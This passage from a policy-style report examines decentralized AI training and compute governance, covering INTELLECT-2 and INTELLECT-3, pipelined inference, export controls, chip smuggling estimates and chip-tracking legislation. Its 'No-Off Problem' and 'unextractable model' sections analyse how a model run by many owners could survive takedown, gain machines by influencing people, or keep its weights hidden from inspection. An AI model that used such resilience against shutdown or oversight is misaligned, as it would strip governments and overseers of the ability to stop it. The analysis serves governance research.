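Most of these differences are too small to mean much. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra correct answer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller models' scores on such tests varied by 5 to 15 points depending only on the random numbers used to generate the answers.

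When they retested the larger models under common conditions, they found "no meaningful improvement over QwQ-32B". In July 2025, Kryś and colleagues had cited the same research to say that INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than its base model. The version of that research published in October supports only the finding of no meaningful improvement.

Decentralization may not be why INTELLECT-2 showed little or no improvement over QwQ-32B. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same result for most of the early models they tested that were made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing reasoning model. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B was hard to improve because it had already had so much of this training, and they recommend starting from a different model. They also failed to teach INTELLECT-2 to think for a requested number of tokens, which they attribute at least partly to the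 short run. Training the same model on the same problems in one cluster would have tested whether decentralization was responsible, but they did not report such a run.

INTELLECT-2 therefore shows that strangers' machines can supply usable answers quickly enough to keep a training cluster busy, but it is not good evidence that the method produces a better model.

### INTELLECT-3 returned to one cluster

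For its next model, Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200s in a single cluster for two months. It started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai that uses 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token, and trained it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*).

INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on AIME 2024 and 69.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 84.6 and 61.5 for Z.ai's finished version of the same base model. These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's, but INTELLECT-3 also used a different starting model and different training data, so the gains do not show that a central cluster trains better.

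Even inside the cluster, the servers that generated answers worked independently. Senghaas and colleagues first used standard software to coordinate them, but adding servers soon stopped helping. They then ran each server separately, and output grew in proportion to the number of servers. During reinforcement learning, 44 servers generated answers and 16 trained the model.

Slow connections alone would not have ruled out using distant machines to write the answers. INTELLECT-3's weights take up 212 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending them at INTELLECT-2's average broadcast speed would take about 48 minutes, or roughly two of INTELLECT-3's 25-minute steps. The training software accepted an answer even if as many as eight successive versions of the model had written parts of it.

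Memory and testing would have been harder to spread across contributors' machines. Each writing machine would need enough memory to hold those 212 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary gaming computer has. INTELLECT-3 also learned to write and repair software, and scoring that work requires running untrusted programs safely. Prime Intellect built a separate system for this and ran more than 4,000 isolated test environments on it at once. INTELLECT-2's contributors had tested simple programs on their own machines, but Jaghouar and colleagues say more complex tasks would need stronger isolation.

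### How much AI computing splits this way

In INTELLECT-2, the contributors wrote answers using about four times as much computing as the training cluster used. Jaghouar and colleagues report a measured average of 4.5 times, so writing answers took 80% to 82% of the total. In INTELLECT-3, writing answers took 44 of 60 servers, or 73%. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to grow as problems get harder, because a model that rarely succeeds needs more attempts to produce each useful one.

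These shares leave out pretraining. At one step every 21 minutes, a two-week run has at most 960 steps. If each step used 4,096 answers of 10,000 tokens, generating the answers took about 2.5 × 10^21 operations. Taken literally, the 4:1 ratio implies that contributors generated about 12 tokens for every one the cluster trained on, which would raise that figure to about 3 × 10^22.

Alibaba had pretrained the underlying model, Qwen2.5-32B, on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. INTELLECT-2's contributors therefore did less than 1% of the computing behind the finished model, and almost all the rest took place in Alibaba's data centers.

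Other developers may use far more reinforcement learning. If a company used equal amounts of computing for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and 80% of the reinforcement learning share went into writing answers, 40% of the total could be split up this way. Leading companies seldom publish these proportions, or how many chips they use to serve customers, so there is no reliable figure for the whole industry.

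Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* warns that a shift toward reinforcement learning could reduce the need for the large facilities and fiber connections that make training easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand this kind of training well. For now, INTELLECT-2 suggests that developers can distribute the work of generating training text long before they can distribute the work of updating the model.

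### Running one model on several machines

Inference for customers also splits easily when the model fits on one machine, and if a machine fails, only the requests it was handling have to start again.

A model too large for one machine has to be divided. Petals, a volunteer system from 2022, puts consecutive layers on different computers. Each token passes through all of them in order, and the model can't begin the next token until it has finished the last:

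time per token = number of machines × (computing time + network delay)

Bandwidth is a minor problem here. A typical 70-billion-parameter model passes about 16 kilobytes per token from one machine to the next, which takes 2 milliseconds at 60 megabits per second. The network delay can easily be ten times as long, and every token incurs it at every machine.

Long reports that Petals reached up to 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. That speed is tolerable for a short reply, but a reasoning model that generates 10,000 tokens would take about 28 minutes to answer.

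Larger models need more machines and are slower still. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes in 16-bit form, which fills 84 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If every card were in a different home and each handover took 20 milliseconds, one token would take 1.7 seconds. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would reduce this to 21 cards and 0.4 seconds per token, which is still slower than Petals.

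The delay matters less for work that nobody is waiting for. A chain of machines can process many answers at once, each at a different point in the chain, so it can produce text much faster in total than it produces any one answer. Prime Intellect split models this way in SYNTHETIC-2, a project that used contributed machines to generate training data.

### The No-Off Problem

Long's No-Off Problem is the difficulty of stopping a model that many owners run together. The problem gets worse if the model earns money, because its owners then have a reason to keep running it. Long worries most about a model that can influence people and therefore gain new machines.

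A divided model runs only as long as at least one copy of every part is online. Suppose a network divides a model into *S* parts and keeps *R* copies of each on separate machines. If each machine disappears with probability *q*, independently of the others, then:

chance that every part survives = (1 − *q*^*R*)^*S*

If a model is split into ten parts with three copies of each, it has a 26% chance of still working after half the machines are lost. Ten copies of each part raise that chance to 99%, but it falls to about 1% if 90% of the machines are lost. A police operation would not pick machines at random, so it might do more damage than the formula implies, particularly if many copies of one part were in the same country.

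Long describes how outside opponents could stop such a model during training by joining the network and contributing harmful updates until the run fails. This would be expensive, and it would not work if the network could check every contribution with little computation. TOPLOC comes close to doing this for written answers, but not for gradients. Long thinks that if the checks were nearly perfect, the only remaining option might be physical, such as disrupting communications.

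In Long's design, the income that keeps owners in the network depends on the model being unextractable, meaning nobody can copy it and run it more cheaply elsewhere.

### Can a model be unextractable?

Even when a model is divided among participants, one of them could repeatedly leave and rejoin under new names, collecting a different part each time. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) propose changing the parts regularly so that those collected at different times do not fit together.

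In a simplified example, each part of a model is a single number instead of a table of parameters. Suppose the first part multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The network picks a random number, such as 3, then multiplies the first part by it and divides the second by it. The parts are now 18 and 2/3, which still multiply to 12. Later it does the same with 5, which gives 90 and 2/15. Someone who combines the old 18 with the new 2/15 gets 2.4 instead of 12.

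In the real method, the random number is a random invertible matrix *T*, and the two neighboring tables of parameters change like this:

*V*_new = *VT*

*U*_new = *T*⁻¹*U*

*V*_new *U*_new = *VTT*⁻¹*U* = *VU*

These changes add little overhead. In an example with a 1-billion-parameter model, a change every 30 seconds slowed inference by about 3% and increased memory use by 10%. Small models trained with these changes performed as well as models trained without them.

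Long and colleagues then tried to repair a 1-billion-parameter model assembled from mismatched parts. It initially performed no better than a model with random parameters, and retraining it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model of equal quality from scratch. That would be a serious deterrent for a large model, but it falls short of Long's 2024 standard that extraction should cost more than training from scratch.

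The test may also overstate the protection, because it created a mismatch between every pair of neighboring layers. A real network would probably keep several layers together on each machine, which would leave fewer mismatches to repair. All the experiments were simulations on single machines.

An attacker who collects all the parts at the same moment can defeat the method, because parts from the same moment fit together. Long and colleagues assume that an attacker has too few machines to do this, and they note that the protection works only while each part has few copies.

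A large network could easily break that condition. For example, a network might have ten parts, with 100 copies of each, and assign machines to them at random. Someone who owned 20 of its 1,000 machines would have about a 21% chance of holding all ten parts at once, and could rejoin to try again. The network could restrict each owner to one part, but only if it could tell which machines belonged to the same owner. Using more parts would make the attack harder, but would also slow down every answer.

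Long's design thus needs many copies of each part to survive a crackdown but few to keep the model secret. Secrecy also makes recovery harder. If every copy of one part disappears, an old backup of it no longer fits the rest of the model. Participants could all save their parts at an agreed time, but a restart would need a surviving copy of every part from that time.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method would prevent outsiders from inspecting or disabling the weights, which could help people run harmful services without fear of a takedown. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together. But an unextractable model would be easier to destroy than one whose weights are public. A state could destroy it by removing every copy of a single part, while anyone with a complete copy of an open model and a large enough computer can run it without a network.

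## Export controls and the traceability of AI chips

Anyone can copy an open model for almost nothing, but training or running a large one requires AI chips, which only a few companies can make. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the closest thing to a test of whether a government can keep AI chips from determined buyers.

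### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI accelerators but do not manufacture them. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading designs, and it prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Companies such as Super Micro and Dell then build the accelerators into servers.

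Even different generations of chips depend on the same factories. The think tank IFP notes that Nvidia's Hopper chips (including the H100 and H200) use the same TSMC process technology as its newer Blackwell chips (such as the B200). In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters relied mainly on Hopper chips. China's Huawei designs its own accelerators, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many it can make.

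In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that four properties make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can deny someone chips but cannot take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how many operations they perform. Its supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies.

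These properties apply best to very large training runs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that, and Pluralis's Agora run used about a four-hundredth. Developers also report these totals themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has an independent technical way to check them.

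### How many chips reached China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

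Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the allegations may be false, some of the chips may never have reached China, and other smuggling has gone unnoticed. In simplified form:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China / share of smuggling that came to light

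Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If a quarter of all smuggling was discovered, which is about Epoch AI's central guess, the total smuggled would be 600,000. If only a tenth was discovered, it would be 1.5 million, and if 80% was, it would be less than 190,000. Nobody has measured how much chip smuggling is discovered, so Epoch AI based its guess partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

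Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged chips. One involves servers made by Super Micro. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. That gap does not prove the other chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

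The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities on offer implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable.

The newsletter ChinaTalk has also published an estimate. Epoch AI compares the three:

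| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates overlap partly because they share evidence. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI drew on CNAS for its count of dealers. Epoch AI also averaged the results of its two methods, which narrowed the range, but both methods could be wrong in the same direction.

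Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would be enough to buy about 128,000 H100s at $25,000 each. A gap this large fits the other evidence of large-scale smuggling, although two countries' trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons.

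The controls made chips more expensive. Several of the cases Epoch AI collected imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 per H100. In one case, chips worth about $50 million at that price sold for $103 million in China, and in another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million.

In late 2025, the decentralized training network Templar had an effective speed equal to that of about 2,250 H100s. Smugglers had probably moved almost 300 times as much computing power. Export controls that let this much hardware through could not stop a project the size of Covenant-72B from getting chips.

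But the Chinese buyers had advantages that such a project would lack. They probably spent more than $10 billion, whereas Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading decentralized-training start-ups had together raised about $145 million, enough for 5,800 H100s. Selling restricted chips is also legal inside China. A network that both the American and Chinese governments wanted to stop would have no comparable place to run its machines.

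The United States has also changed its mind several times about how much to restrict chip exports. In April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and in July it relented. In January 2026 it began allowing case-by-case sales of the much stronger H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that this rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. The results of the export controls, like those of China's ban on Bitcoin mining, may not show what a government could achieve if it tried as hard as possible.

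### The Super Micro prosecution

In the largest criminal case so far, American prosecutors accuse people connected to Super Micro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 Nvidia chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment alleges that most of the servers reached China, but it specifies only $510 million worth that did, in April and May 2025.

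Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to Super Micro, has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, denies the charges against him, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

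Sun's guilty plea became public in October 2026, about 17 months after the shipments specified in the indictment. By comparison, training Covenant-72B took about three months. Prosecutions may deter other smugglers, and investigators who catch a smuggler can often trace earlier shipments, but a case that takes this long will not stop a training run already under way. An American court also has no practical way to recover chips from a data center in China.

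Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

### Chip-location and whistleblower bills

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law on tracking chips after they leave the United States. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three of them to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

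- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

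The Chip Security Act leaves the method to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections of data centers, statements from the companies that own the chips, and location signals from the chips themselves. A simple way to check a location is to send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so:

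maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 kilometers per millisecond / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method is accurate enough to tell a chip in Germany from one in China, though not always to tell which side of a border a chip is on.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

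Nvidia's products make Foster's account more believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could reveal which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require foreign neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use the software, which can track chips for American government audits.

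The law might be slow to take effect. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version that gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable". That version also allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be unannounced. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that owners could prepare for inspections they know about.

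Chips sold before the requirement begins might never get a tracking feature, but their share of the world's AI computing power would shrink quickly. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would make up 40% of it after one year and 16% after two. However, the bill covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI company employees who report dangers or lawbreaking. Neither is among the three chip bills that Scott approved for the defense package.

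Informants could be useful against a decentralized run because so many people take part. At least 70 peers contributed to Covenant-72B. If each independently had a 1% chance of reporting a forbidden run, the chance of at least one report would be about 50% (1 − 0.99⁷⁰). An anonymous participant might know little about the others, but could still tell investigators that the run exists and which services it uses.

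### Accelerators compared with mining machines and relays

Accelerators are much more expensive than the hardware behind Bitcoin or Tor. The mining company IREN gives a figure of nearly $19 million per exahash per second, which works out to about $3,800 for a machine that computes 200 trillion hashes per second. An H100 costs more than six times as much, and each of Covenant-72B's peers needed eight chips that were newer and more powerful than the H100.

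| | AI accelerator | Bitcoin mining machine | Tor relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $25,000 for an H100 | About $3,800 | A spare computer, or a few dollars a month for a small rented server |
| Makers | A few designers, most of which rely on TSMC | Three main makers, all Chinese | Any computer maker |
| Resale | Legal in many countries, but export controls restrict sales across some borders | Large international market | Ordinary used computers will do |
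| Registration | No worldwide register, but sellers and cloud companies keep records | Varies by country | Operators publish each relay's address so that people can use it |

Governments could probably control the supply of mining machines too, but China let its manufacturers keep selling abroad after it banned mining at home. A concentrated supply chain gives a government power over buyers only if the government is willing to restrict its own companies' sales.

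Controlling sales would hardly work against Tor. A relay needs so little computing power that a government would have to restrict ordinary computers.

### Gaming graphics cards

Gaming cards are the main exception to the idea that governments can track AI hardware. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, many through ordinary shops, and no government keeps a list of the owners. Export controls do affect the most powerful cards. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, Nvidia introduced a slower version of the RTX 4090 for China.

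There is still no precise estimate of how many gaming cards could be pooled for training, and Kryś and colleagues leave that question to future research. Ethereum mining peaked at more than ten million cards in 2022, which is a rough minimum because many gamers never used their cards for mining.

A good gaming card of that period could perform around 40 trillion 16-bit operations per second. On paper, ten million cards running at 40% of that speed would match about 400,000 H100s, each running at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second. In 100 days, the cards could perform about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, almost three times the estimated total for training xAI's Grok 4.

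Limited memory makes much of this power hard to use. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, training a single layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 51 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes and its successor, the RTX 5090, has 32, so neither can hold even one layer. Splitting a layer between homes would require the kind of traffic that Meta kept inside each server, and that traffic would take hours per training step over a home connection.

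Developers can choose models with smaller layers and compress the data that machines send one another. Agora did both, and its 330 contributed machines did about as much training in 40 days as 19 H100s would have. The machines were not all connected at the same time, so 330 constantly available ones could do more.

Matching Grok 4's computation in 100 days would take about 2.5 million machines at Agora's average output per contributed machine. The world has enough gaming cards for that. But the estimate holds only if a network thousands of times larger would be just as efficient and could train a much bigger model on the same kind of cards, and nobody has shown this. The organizers would also have to persuade millions of owners to join and keep paying for electricity.

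Unlike tracking data centers, tracking gaming cards would require a government to monitor the possessions of millions of ordinary people. Controlling future cards through their manufacturers would be easier. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments could base export controls more on memory speed and on the connections between chips in a server, two of the main differences between gaming cards and accelerators.

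### How much governments could keep track of

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, think the fear of untraceable training is exaggerated. They told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computing power to train the most advanced models, even if a developer spreads the work over several sites. Governments could track these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Cloud companies also know who rents large amounts of computing power and could tell the government.

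Kryś and colleagues are more worried. They expect distributed and decentralized training to make runs harder to detect and shut down, because each cloud company sees only what happens on its own machines. They also think efforts to make these companies identify their customers and monitor large jobs are progressing too slowly. But they expect export controls to remain useful.

The evidence on existing monitoring methods partly supports both sides. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says governments can already use cloud companies' billing and usage records. It also cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in data centers whose operators cooperated. But researchers have not systematically tested the software against people who try to fool it, and it becomes less accurate when a training run is split across several cloud companies.

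Even 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software misjudges 5% of each kind. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the customer's identity or the number of chips used, to decide which flagged jobs to examine.

The smuggling cases also suggest that tracking purchases is harder than Heim and Pilz imply. They mainly described well-known technology companies, which have little reason to hide what they buy. Intermediaries trying to conceal the final buyer moved tens of thousands of chips before prosecutors brought charges. Still, the biggest alleged operations were discovered, and buying enough chips for a leading model would probably attract more attention than buying a few hundred.

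Much of the disagreement is about which models governments need to control. Heim and Pilz are persuasive about the most advanced models, which need more chips than almost anyone can afford. If much smaller models were dangerous enough to ban, a list of a dozen companies would miss most of the people who could train them. Kryś and colleagues are therefore right to worry about smaller training runs, even if decentralized projects never catch up with the leading companies.

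In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper for the research institute MIRI, Rahman (2026) warns that dispersed training could let developers escape rules that assume large, detectable clusters. Rahman argues that regulators must design their rules to detect and prevent this, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting.

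### Which controls need other governments

The United States can impose some controls on AI chips on its own. Nvidia, AMD and Google are American companies, so Congress can restrict what they export and require tracking features in their chips. American courts can also punish people within their jurisdiction who break these rules.

Cutting off the supply of chips more completely would require help from the other countries in the supply chain. TSMC is in Taiwan, ASML is in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron is in Japan, and the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory are in South Korea. The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their export controls with American ones. They might be reluctant, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal.

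Catching smuggled chips also depends on the countries they pass through. If Malaysia and China compared their customs records, they could investigate the missing $3.2 billion shipment by shipment. But China has little reason to help enforce restrictions aimed at its own companies.

A worldwide limit on training would require China's cooperation, because Huawei can make chips without Nvidia and Chinese dealers can openly sell the restricted chips that reach the country. If the American and Chinese governments both enforced the limit, smugglers would lose their main market, and a decentralized network would have far fewer places to buy chips or run them. Today's smuggling figures would then be a poor basis for estimating how many chips such a network could get.

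The two governments would also need ways to check on each other. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the technology most useful for verifying a treaty, such as chips that securely count their own operations, is the least developed. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began at the end of 2026, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, the governments would have to rely mainly on inspections, electricity use and the records of companies that sell or rent out chips.
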